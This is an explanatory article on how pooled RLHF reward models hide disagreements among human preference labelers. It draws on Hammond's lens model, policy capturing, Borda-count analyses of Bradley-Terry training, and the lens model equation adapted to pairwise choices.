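# Surfacing hidden policy disagreements among human preference labelers

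## Preference labels, judgment policies and cognitive feedback

Preference labelers compare or rate an AI system's responses so that its developers can train it on their choices. Their labels record these choices but not the reasons for them. One labeler may prefer a response for its warnings and another may prefer it for its thoroughness, and their labels will match until they have to choose between a response with better warnings and a more thorough one. Psychologists have been able to estimate such differences from people's judgments alone since the 1950s, and since 1965 they have shown people the estimates to study the effects. They did this with clinicians and parties to disputes, so it is unclear how much of their work applies to preference labeling.

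### How choices become training

The labels feed a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer starts with a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text, and usually from written examples of good answers as well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and the philosopher Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divide up the rest a little differently, but the steps come to this:

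1. The model writes two or more responses to one prompt, and a labeler picks the better one or ranks them.
2. If several labelers judged the same responses, the developer combines their labels, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It can then score any response, including ones no labeler ever saw.
4. The developer trains the language model by trial and error to write responses that score well, usually with a penalty for straying too far from a reference model.

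In its usual form the reward model gives each response a number r, and only the gap between two numbers matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a predicted 50% chance that a labeler picks A, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 88%. The formula has no term for who the labeler is. A developer who trains one such model on everyone's choices gets a pooled reward model, in which people who want different things share a single set of scores. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train on the choices directly without a reward model, but they use the same kind of label.

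That label records little. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interfaces that ask for a preference on a five-point or eight-point scale, and says that an early Anthropic project using the eight-point scale still reduced each answer to a binary choice before training its reward model. The chosen response is often only better than the alternative and may not be correct. Developers also tend to omit the labeler's identity from what they publish. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), few public datasets have several labelers per item and preserve each person's own labels. The well-known HelpSteer2 dataset has only combined scores, and PRISM gives each conversation to a single participant, so no two people judge the same responses.

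Many teams now also use preference labels generated by AI models, and according to Lambert the balance between human and AI labels in the latest systems is unknown. The discussion below covers human labels.

### Two labelers and a medical question

In an invented example, a user who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks whether they can have ibuprofen for a sore back. Response A is cautious. It warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys in people on such drugs, explains how, and advises asking a pharmacist first. Response B is direct and says that a dose or two will do most people no harm. Two labelers, Ruth and Omar, both choose A.

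Ruth chose Response A for its warning. Omar chose it because, unlike B, it explains itself; he doesn't object to warnings but gives them little weight. The second pair answers a question about sleeping tablets. Response C only urges the user to see a doctor before taking anything. Response D recommends a tablet and explains at length how it works, but gives no warning. Ruth chose C and Omar chose D.

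Caution and detail are *cues* here, features of a response that may influence the judgment. Length and warmth would be others. A *cue weight* is how strongly a cue moves one person's judgment when the other measured cues stay fixed. A person's *judgment policy* is the rule, usually a set of such weights, that describes how they turn the features of a case into a judgment. (The full phrase matters, because in reinforcement learning "policy" on its own means the behavior of the trained model.) Suppose Ruth's weights are 2 for caution and 0.5 for detail, and Omar's are the reverse. Score each pair by how far the first response exceeds the second on each cue:

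| Pair | Caution | Detail | Ruth's total | Omar's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compared with B | +1 | +1 | 2.5, chooses A | 2.5, chooses A |
| C compared with D | +1 | −1 | 1.5, chooses C | −1.5, chooses D |

Ruth and Omar have identical totals on the first pair, so they would have reported the same strength of preference even on a finer rating scale. This is *false agreement*, in which different judgment policies produce matching judgments, and it lasts as long as caution and detail rise and fall together. In *false disagreement*, two people share a judgment policy but give different labels because at least one of them applies it inconsistently.

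The example is simplified, but the features it uses occur in real AI answers. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) treats recommendation and caution as separate features of AI medical answers, and reports that the share of medication mentions with a recommendation and no caution ranged from 10% to 56% across the models it compared. A labeler who sees responses from several models will therefore see many pairs that differ on caution.

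There is also decent evidence that judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians with AI judges on whether medical answers left out something important. When both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. Because this study compares people with AI, it applies only loosely to Ruth and Omar. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) is more relevant because it compares people with each other as they decide whether one sentence follows from another. Labelers who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label, but labelers often agreed on a label while giving different kinds of reason. *LiTEx* (2025) calls this "within-label variation" and notes that it has received less attention than open disagreement. Both works rely on people's written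 explanations, which don't measure how much weight each person gave to each cue.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by physicians on whether AI medical answers met set criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. HealthBench's creators had suggested that the causes included risk tolerance and communication style, which resemble the differences between Ruth and Omar. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the labels, but this does not rule out such differences, because the 2.4% measures leniency, or whether some physicians pass more answers than others overall. Ruth and Omar could be equally lenient on average and still disagree whenever caution and detail conflict. That kind of disagreement would fall within the 81.8% of variance that neither the physician nor the criterion explained,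 along with inconsistency and other unmeasured factors. The analysis cannot show how much of that remainder comes from differing weights.

### The lens model without a right answer

The underlying framework comes from Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception. He thought of a perceiver as someone trying to infer something they cannot observe directly from several fallible cues. The usual diagram puts the hidden truth on the left, the judgment on the right and the cues in a column between them. Lines fan out from the truth to the cues and converge again on the judgment, as light does through a lens. The left-hand lines represent how well each cue tracks the truth, and the right-hand lines represent how heavily the person relies on it.

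Kenneth Hammond, Brunswik's student, extended the lens model beyond perception research in 1955. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe the two studies he drew on. In one, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and the patients' IQ scores served as the correct answers. Hammond could fit one equation to the IQ scores and another to each clinician's estimates, then compare them. Some clinicians relied on cues that did not predict IQ, while others neglected useful cues.

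*Represented but misread* (2026) applies this full form to language models that had to tell truthful reviews from deceptive ones. After post-training, the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although that cue was almost unrelated to the truth (a correlation of .03), and they ignored first-person pronouns, the most informative cue (−.33). It makes sense to call this weighting a mistake because the left side of the lens records which reviews were truthful.

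In Hammond's other study, clinicians used psychological tests to predict how patients would respond to surgical anesthesia. No objective measure of the response existed, so the lens model had no left side, and Hammond instead compared the equations fitted to two judges, a medic and a psychologist. This *single-system* form of the lens model, which has cues and judgments but no correct answer, has since become the most widely used version. Dhami and Mumpower list several legitimate reasons for not having a correct answer, taken from the methodologist Ray Cooksey. Two of them fit preference labels well: there may be no definitive answer, or the researcher may only want to know whether people agree.

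Ruth and Omar disagree about how much explanation a warning is worth, which pharmacology cannot settle, although it can settle whether ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril. Coyne distinguishes three roles for labelers. They may stand in for the developers and guess what the developers would have chosen. They may supply evidence about a matter of fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. In that last role, there is no outside standard for judging a labeler wrong, so the single-system form is the natural one. But a labeler who stands in for the developers can be wrong about what they want, and a labeler who overlooks a false dosage has made an error, which nobody should record as a preference for brevity. Real comparisons mix judgments of fact and value, often within one response,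 so the single-system form suits the value-laden part of a label but is a poor guide to the factual part.

Cooksey thought that a lens model without its left side was no longer truly Brunswikian, because it leaves out the environment that the judge is trying to fit. For labeling, this means that an analyst can describe Ruth's and Omar's weights and say how far apart they are, but cannot tell from those numbers whose weights are better.

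### Policy capturing and two kinds of feedback

*Policy capturing*, also called judgment analysis, is the statistical estimation of a person's judgment policy from many of their judgments. Dhami and Mumpower illustrate it with a study of British bail decisions. The researchers used legal guidelines, interviews with judges and observation of hearings to choose nine cues that might matter, including the seriousness of the offense and the defendant's ties to the community. They wrote 41 hypothetical cases in which the cues varied, and 81 judges decided every case. Seven of the cases were duplicates, to check whether a judge would decide the same way twice, and the researchers held out seven others to test the fitted models.

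Traditionally the next step is a regression for each person separately:

judgment = b₀ + b₁ × cue₁ + b₂ × cue₂ + … + error

The cue weights are the b's put on a common scale. When labelers choose between two responses, the outcome is the choice and the cues are differences between the responses, as in the table above.

Equations this simple predict people's judgments surprisingly well. Hammond fitted a model of each clinician on 39 patients and tested it on the other 39. The median correlation between the predictions and the clinicians' actual estimates was 0.85. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) applies the same view of judgment to data labeling, and cites earlier findings that people weigh cues very differently even when they know the task well. A good fit does not show that people do this arithmetic in their heads. Hammond later admitted that he had overemphasized regression,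 and other researchers have since modeled judgments with simpler rules, some of which use only one cue.

Asking people to describe their judgment policies can give inaccurate answers. The clinicians in the inkblot study could not accurately state the weights they used, and in later work, people were better at picking out their own policy from a set than at describing it unaided.

Existing work on preference data comes close to policy capturing, but it fits weights to a group of labelers instead of to each person. *What's In My Human Feedback?* traces much of the preference in seven datasets to a small number of interpretable features. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fits linear weights to such features. In SHP, a dataset drawn from Reddit, a more direct style has a weight of +0.144 and minimal detail has a weight of −0.172. If half the labelers judged like Ruth and half like Omar, the group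 would show moderate weights on both caution and detail, which would describe neither of them.

Once an analyst has a person's weights, showing them to that person is a form of *cognitive feedback*, which is information about how a person judges, how the task works, or how well the two match. *Outcome feedback* is information about the correct answer or the result after each judgment. Hammond developed the distinction in two 1965 papers, one with David Summers and one with Frederick Todd, on people learning to predict a quantity from several imperfect cues. The paper with Todd introduced cognitive feedback as a procedure. After each block of 25 trials, participants saw how heavily they had relied on each cue and how well each cue predicted the answer. They did better than participants who only learned the right answer each time.

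Labelers sometimes get something like outcome feedback, when developers check their labels against "gold" labels that the developers wrote. This is reasonable for factual questions, but for questions of value it measures conformity with the developers. Without a correct answer, cognitive feedback can't describe the task or how well a person's judgments match it. It can still describe the person's own judgment policy, which can be compared with someone else's. Expectations should be modest, because reviewers of the later experiments concluded that information about one's own judgments does little to improve accuracy compared with information about the task.

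Also in 1965, Hammond proposed that people can be in conflict even when their interests don't clash, because they weigh the same information differently. In 1975, Hammond and three colleagues brought this line of research together under the name social judgment theory. Muzafer Sherif's theory of how a person's existing opinion affects their response to a persuasive message has the same name but is a different theory.

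Studies of labelers need to test whether policy capturing can expose differences that the labels hide, whether showing people those differences increases their agreement, and whether it improves their deliberation, whether or not they end up agreeing. Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the others. In the early conflict experiments, pairs who worked through cases together gave up their opposed judgment policies and moved toward a common one, but they kept disagreeing because each person had become less consistent in applying it.

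## What pooled training keeps and loses when labelers disagree

RLHF is often described as averaging disagreement away, which is accurate when labelers split evenly between two responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a typical example in which one user prefers a formal response, another a casual one, and a reward model trained on both scores the two about equally, which suits neither user. The description fits less well when the split is uneven or there are three or more responses to rank. It also leaves out a step before training in which many developers discard the disagreement outright.

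### A 60/40 split

The formula given earlier for the chance that a labeler prefers A to B is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Training adjusts the scores until the model's predictions come as close as possible to the labels. For a single pair with many labels, and scores free to take any value, the fit is exact, so the formula also works backward. If a share p of the labels favor A, then

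r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 90/10 split among labelers gives a reward gap of 2.20, and a 60/40 split gives 0.41. Disagreement therefore shows up in a pooled reward model as a smaller gap. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry model has no other way to represent disagreement.

Different kinds of disagreement can produce the same gap. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers always choose A and the other 40 always choose B. In a second population, all 100 are nearly indifferent, and each picks A 60% of the time. A gets 60% of the labels in both populations, and the gap depends only on p, so it is 0.41 in both. But a system that always writes A will give 40 people in the first population a response they would reject every time, and will bother hardly anyone in the second.

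Better statistics can't solve this if the labels are anonymous. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no estimator of the kind used in most machine learning can reliably recover the spread of preferences from such labels. It also proves that two labels per person are enough if they are known to come from the same person. Suppose every labeler judges the same pair twice. In the firm groups, 60% choose A both times, 40% choose B both times and nobody switches. Among the near-indifferent labelers, 36% choose A twice, 16% choose B twice and 48% switch, provided that their two choices are independent. (Real labelers may remember their first answer, and some have unstable preferences.) *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys related results showing that one comparison per labeler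 cannot distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one, but two can, under mild conditions. A labeler ID on each label therefore preserves information that no later analysis can restore, and it takes almost no effort to keep.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote before training the reward model. This removes even the smaller gap, because a 60/40 pair then looks the same as a unanimous one in the training data.

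Even if the gap is small, the finished system may not reflect the split. Halpern and colleagues analyze an idealized version of the last training stage, in which the language model's probability of writing a response is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(βr), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. β grows as the developer weakens the penalty for straying from the reference model. With β at 10, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that was equally likely to write either response would end up writing A 98% of the time, even though the labels split 60/40.

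### Why B can beat A

With three or more responses, pooled training has to turn many comparisons into one ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity. It proves that with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen labeler prefers it to another response.

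Take three new responses to one prompt. Suppose 55% of labelers rank them A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. Each cell below shows the share of labelers who prefer the response on the left, and the last column adds them up. (Using the sum instead of the average does not change the order.)

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
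| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

B gets the highest score, although 55% of labelers prefer A to B. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these shares gives scores of about 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. Those scores predict that 63% of labelers will choose B over A, but only 45% do. With one score per response, the model cannot reproduce all three comparisons, and fitting the unanimous preference for B over C more closely makes it less accurate on A against B.

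Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. B's predicted shares are 0.63 against A and 0.82 against C, which sum to 1.45, as in the table. Because a response's predicted total rises with its score, ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by total.

If the developer takes majority votes first, which looks like routine cleaning, the winner changes to A. Training then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins: two for A, one for B and none for C. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces training objectives that correspond to different voting rules, so that a developer can choose the rule deliberately.

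Borda count also depends on how often each response appears in the data. In the example, B comes first only if C makes up more than a tenth of the sampled responses, and A comes first below that share. Shirali and colleagues estimated how strongly different political groups favored each answer to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They found that changing how often each answer came up for comparison could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top answer for 136. The effect persists even with unlimited labels.

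Pooled training follows the share of labels that favor each response, not how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly students from high-income families. Information about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, slightly annoys the majority and greatly helps the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit and 20% gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 points, but 80% of the labels go against mentioning the grant, so pooled training does too. Pooled training and averaging the benefits give the same ranking if people's preferences vary around the average in the same way for every response. In general, though, no algorithm can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

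Borda count can also reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who favor A pretended to rank B last, the scores would be 1.10 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.00 for C, and A would win. Labelers need a rough idea of how the others judge to try this, so anyone who plans to show labelers each other's weights runs this risk.

The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, pairs drawn uniformly at random, unlimited labels, and a reward model that can give any response any score. The version in Halpern and colleagues allows any sampling distribution. Relaxing the last condition weakens the result more. Real reward models score responses from shared features, and training a simple model of that kind can rank a response below one that every labeler considers worse. The outcome also depends on how labels are collected. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026)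 cites a proof that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison. Borda count is best treated as the ideal result of pooled training when every label counts, and real systems will deviate from it by varying amounts.

### What labelers disagree about

The theory assumes that labelers who disagree want different things, but they might just be making mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined this in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), using two datasets built mostly from real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four labelers judged which response in each pair was better and whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five labelers scored each response for helpfulness. HelpSteer2's creators first released only the combined scores, but have since released the individual ones.

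Labelers disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight or absent. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one labeler thought the first response was significantly better and at least one thought the second was. The researchers listed the causes of disagreement in 100 divided pairs from each dataset, then three of them classified 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

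| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the AI is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
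| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The most common cause was length and detail, which cue weights can describe. Ruth and Omar's disagreement over explanation would fall into this category. Ambiguous prompts are different, because two labelers with identical weights can disagree if they understand the request differently. Disagreements over errors are not all due to carelessness either, since the researchers note that people may notice the same mistake and differ over how much it matters. The classification was only moderately reliable, with an agreement statistic of just under 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it depends on the researchers' interpretation of why people disagreed. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most disagreement is noise.

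Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset and tested whether the gap between a pair's two scores could identify the pairs on which labelers sharply disagreed. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen divided pair above a randomly chosen undivided one. Random guessing would give 0.5. On MultiPref, four single-score models, including two large ones from other developers, scored between 0.40 and 0.49, with gaps about as large for divided pairs as for undivided ones. An AI judge did no better, naming a winner in 73.8% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which labelers agreed.

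This seems to conflict with the formula, under which a split vote should shrink the gap. Majority voting explains part of the discrepancy, but the models also failed when they trained on every individual label. The formula describes a pair that many people have labeled, whereas these tests used new pairs, where a model has to predict whether people will disagree. Training on all the labels did shrink the gaps, but it shrank them for uncontroversial pairs too, so the models became less confident in general without learning which pairs people disagree on. On MultiPref pairs where labelers agreed, the predicted probability of the preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

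### Prompts with several acceptable responses

Forcing labelers to choose between two responses can also record a disagreement when they would have been happy with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead showed 20 Malaysian participants three AI responses to each prompt, on subjects such as religion, language and work, and asked whether each response was acceptable. Three participants judged each of 107 prompts. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by a majority of the judges. Keeping only one winner for each of those prompts would discard at least one other response that most judges accepted. The paper opens with the example of Malaysia's independence date, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

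Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard, close to the 79% observed. The figure therefore shows that people were willing to accept several responses, but not that different responses appealed to distinct cultural viewpoints. The evidence for that comes from the participants' written reasons, which describe recognizable local and practical considerations. Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model. A pooled reward model scores every response, so it could in principle give two acceptable ones similar high scores.

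Some evidence suggests that this goes badly in practice. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how many users out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs, and compared their estimates with the predictions of one popular reward model. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. The model was small and is now old, so the gap may be larger or smaller in current models.

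### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't easily find out how current developers handle split labels, because public datasets rarely keep them, as noted earlier, and companies publish little else. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites a 2025 analysis which found that after 2022, the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their labelers were or how those labelers were trained. That finding doesn't show whether companies keep individual labels internally. HelpSteer2 is a useful precedent because Zhang and colleagues could do their analysis only once the individual scores were available.

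### Reward models that keep the differences

Researchers have built two kinds of alternatives to the pooled reward model. Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each response. Group and personalized models use information about who gave each label.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two distributional models. One predicts a mean and a variance for each response, and the other predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. They tested both on an Anthropic dataset in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without marking which labels were which. The models correctly attributed more of the variation to hidden context when the two kinds of label were mixed. The researchers also used the models to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an AI into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed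 data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts. The second distributional model did so for 13% when it scored each response by the low end of its predicted range, but its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by two percentage points. The hidden context here was the labeling instructions, which divide the data more cleanly than differences between people usually do.

Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models on labels from people who disagreed with each other. The best of them detected sharply divided pairs with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. This is better than guessing, but a developer who relied on such a model would miss many divided pairs and wrongly flag many others.

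Fang and colleagues analyze a more basic flaw in mean-and-variance models, which is that comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the variance. The predicted preference depends on the difference between two means divided by their combined spread, so doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves it unchanged. Fang and colleagues show that two extra labels per response solve the problem, one for whether it clears a low bar for quality and one for whether it clears a high bar. Their method raised accuracy on a standard test from 72% to as much as 82% when trained on MultiPref. However, the extra labels came from other AI models, and some of the improvement may reflect those models' earlier training.

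*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent distributional method covered here. Its model uses a technique from image generation to draw many possible scores for a response. The scores can form separate clusters, so the model can represent a response that some people love and others dislike, which a model that predicts only a mean and variance cannot do. The scores formed separate clusters for 63% of responses that human raters had given both low and high marks for helpfulness, but also for 38% of those on which raters were within a point of each other. The model averaged 66.2 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for a single-score model with the same training data and underlying language model. Single-score models with other training data reach 76.9, so as of September 2026 developers have no strong reason to switch for accuracy alone.

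Even a perfect distribution would leave something out. It might show that Responses C and D in the earlier example each have admirers and critics, but not that C's admirers are D's critics. Group and personalized models can capture this because they connect the labels that each person gave. A group model learns separate scores for each type of labeler. One method then trains the language model to serve the worst-off group as well as possible. Shirali and colleagues suggest averaging the groups' scores instead, and using the average to relabel the data. (Whether anyone should combine the groups at all is a separate decision.)

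Personalized models predict each individual's preferences, for instance by inferring them from a set of past choices and applying them to new pairs. Some describe each person by weights on a shared set of reward features, which is close to policy capturing. Accuracy is still limited. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested leading reward models on pairs in which one response met a particular user's criteria and the other violated them. The best model chose correctly 75.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues report that much of the earlier work on group and personalized models used simulated disagreements. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods handle real labelers.

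### Modeling a difference without showing it

A personalized reward model might correctly predict that Ruth will choose C and Omar will choose D, but neither of them would learn anything from it. The model would represent their difference as numbers, often with no obvious connection to caution or detail, and the developer would use those numbers to score more responses. Distributional models are even less informative to a labeler, since a wide range of scores shows that people disagree about a response but not who disagrees or why.

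Most of the uses researchers have found for these models also bypass labelers. Wang and colleagues have the model abstain when its scores are too uncertain. Zhang and colleagues use theirs to find divisive prompts and remove them from benchmarks. But Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers look closely at the responses with the widest ranges, which would at least let developers see the disagreement.

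*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording which people disagree, about which items and how confidently, and only then choosing how the system should respond. An analyst also needs this record to estimate Ruth's and Omar's weights and show them the result. The record has to include repeated judgments, because otherwise a stable difference between two people can look the same as an ambiguous prompt or a labeler who changed their mind.

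## Telling different weights from inconsistent labeling

If Ruth and Omar judge many of the same cases, an equation that Hammond and his colleagues introduced to judgment research in 1964 can largely separate a difference in their weights from inconsistency in applying them.

### The two-person equation

The lens model equation originally compared a person's judgments with the correct answers. To compare two people, the analyst puts the second person's judgments where the correct answers used to be:

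r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

The analyst fits a regression to each person's judgments, using the same cases and the same cues for both. The terms are all correlations:

- r is agreement, the correlation between the two people's actual judgments.
- G is *policy similarity*, the correlation between the predictions of their two fitted judgment policies.
- R₁ and R₂ measure each person's *cognitive control*, or how closely their judgments follow their own fitted policy.
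- C is the correlation between their residuals, the parts of their judgments that the fitted policies fail to predict.

The equation follows from splitting each judgment into a prediction and a residual. Regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every cue. Both people's predictions are weighted sums of the same cues, so Ruth's residuals cannot correlate with Omar's predictions, or his with hers. Any agreement must therefore come from similar predictions (the first term) or similar residuals (the second term). R₁² is the share of variance in the first person's judgments that their fitted policy accounts for, and 1 − R₁² is the share left over.

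Correlations don't depend on the labelers' average scores, so r stays the same if Omar scores every response ten points higher than Ruth does. The equation therefore cannot detect leniency, the personal difference that the HealthBench analysis could isolate.

Suppose that C is 0 and two labelers' ratings correlate at 0.64. The labelers might have identical judgment policies that they apply inconsistently (G = 1, R₁ = R₂ = 0.8), or different policies that they apply with perfect consistency (G = 0.64, R₁ = R₂ = 1). The product GR₁R₂ is 0.64 in both cases, so a developer couldn't tell them apart from an agreement statistic alone.

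The remedies differ, though. If the loose labelers rated every response four times, and their lapses were independent, averaging each labeler's four ratings would raise their agreement from 0.64 to about 0.88. Clearer instructions or shorter sessions might also help. None of this would raise the other two labelers' agreement, because they already apply their policies perfectly. Someone has to decide how to handle their different weights, and more careful labeling would only make the difference easier to see.

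People rarely come close to R = 1. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a study of hiring in which 16 insurance agency managers judged files with 66 cues each. When the researchers tested each manager's fitted policy on new files, R ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. The judgments of two managers with identical weights and an R of 0.70 each would correlate at only 0.49 if C were 0. The average of all the managers' judgments had an R of 0.74, higher than any individual's. That is a good reason to average if the managers want the same kind of employee, but the average would also have a high R if they wanted different kinds.

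### Matching labels from different weights

False agreement is easiest to see in an extreme case. One labeler looks only at caution, another looks only at detail, and both are perfectly consistent. Each chooses whichever response has more of their one cue. If the differences between responses on the two cues follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and neither response tends to be better on average, the labelers make the same choice on this share of pairs:

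1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The formula has a geometric explanation. The two cues can be drawn as arrows on a sheet of paper, separated by an angle whose cosine is ρ. Each pair of responses then corresponds to a random direction on the sheet, and a labeler picks the first response if that direction is within 90 degrees of the arrow for their cue. The labelers disagree when the direction is within 90 degrees of only one arrow. If ρ is 0.9, the arrows are about 26 degrees apart, and the labelers disagree on 26/180 of pairs, or about 14%.

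The table also gives the result for Ruth and Omar, using their earlier weights of 2 and 0.5 and assuming that the two cues vary equally.

| Correlation between caution and detail | One-cue labelers choose alike | Ruth and Omar choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 81% |
| 0 | 50% | 66% |

Two people with no criterion in common can therefore agree on 86% of pairs, which most labeling projects would count as a success. High agreement may only show that the more cautious responses also tended to be more detailed, so it does not establish that labelers share criteria. The disagreement can cause problems for the developer later, because the model in training writes new responses in which caution and detail may not go together.

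G doesn't solve this problem, because it compares what two judgment policies predict for the cases at hand. Both one-cue labelers have an R of 1, and the correlation between their predictions is ρ, so their G is 0.9 even though each relies on a different cue. Dhami and Mumpower make the same point about the original version of the equation, in which a judge can have a high G without weighing the cues correctly if the cues are strongly correlated. An analyst also has to compare the weights, and estimating them requires pairs in which the cues diverge.

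Correlated cues also make it harder for people to notice the difference themselves. Dhami and Mumpower cite a 1974 study by Mumpower and Hammond in which false agreement interfered with people learning from each other. This makes sense because people who keep reaching the same answer have little reason to ask each other how they reached it.

False disagreement can produce almost the same statistics. If two labelers have identical weights and an R of 0.8 each, and their choices reflect an underlying preference that varies somewhat between occasions, their underlying preferences correlate at 0.64. By the same formula, they choose alike on 72% of pairs, compared with 70% for the one-cue labelers at ρ = 0.6. Agreement rates alone therefore wouldn't reveal that the two teams have different problems.

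Showing everyone some pairs twice would reveal the difference. The one-cue labelers would repeat all their choices, while the loose labelers would repeat theirs on only 72% of pairs, so each would disagree with their own earlier choices as often as with the other person's. Different weights are a plausible explanation only when labelers agree with themselves more than with each other.

### From ratings to choices

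Hammond's equation was meant for numerical judgments such as IQ estimates, whereas a preference label is usually a choice between two responses. Coding the choices as 0 and 1 and running the usual linear regression gives misleading results, because a straight line cannot reproduce a jump from 0 to 1. For example, a labeler who always picks the more cautious response is perfectly consistent, but if the differences in caution follow a normal distribution, this labeler's R is about 0.80, the same as for the loose labelers above.

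Two such labelers would make identical choices, so r would be 1. But G·R₁·R₂ would be only 0.64, and C would have to be 1 to make up the rest. Researchers often drop the second term because it is usually small. An analyst who did so here would expect the labelers to disagree fairly often.

Judgment researchers have run into this problem with medical decisions. *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria* calls linear regression "not optimal" for yes-or-no judgments. It compares four techniques on the same data, including logistic regression and a linear regression that uses the judges' confidence ratings to turn yes-or-no answers into a graded scale. The confidence-rating approach suits labeling interfaces that ask how much better one response is than the other. If the developer keeps those answers, the analyst can treat them as numerical ratings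 and use the original equation.

Logistic regression is the natural choice when only the choices survive, because it has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula. The adaptation goes like this:

1. For each labeler, fit a logistic regression that predicts their choices from the differences between the two responses on each cue.
2. Use each fitted policy to calculate a predicted preference gap for every pair. The correlation between two labelers' predicted gaps is G.
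3. For each labeler, divide the variance of the predicted gaps by that variance plus 3.29, the variance of the random element that a logistic model assumes. The result is R².
4. Put G·R₁·R₂ into the arcsine formula in place of ρ to predict how often the two labelers should choose alike, and compare this with how often they do.

If the labelers agree more often than predicted, they probably share some criterion that the cues leave out. This comparison substitutes for C, which has no direct equivalent here because choices do not produce ordinary residuals. It is approximate and requires the interface to show the two responses in random order.

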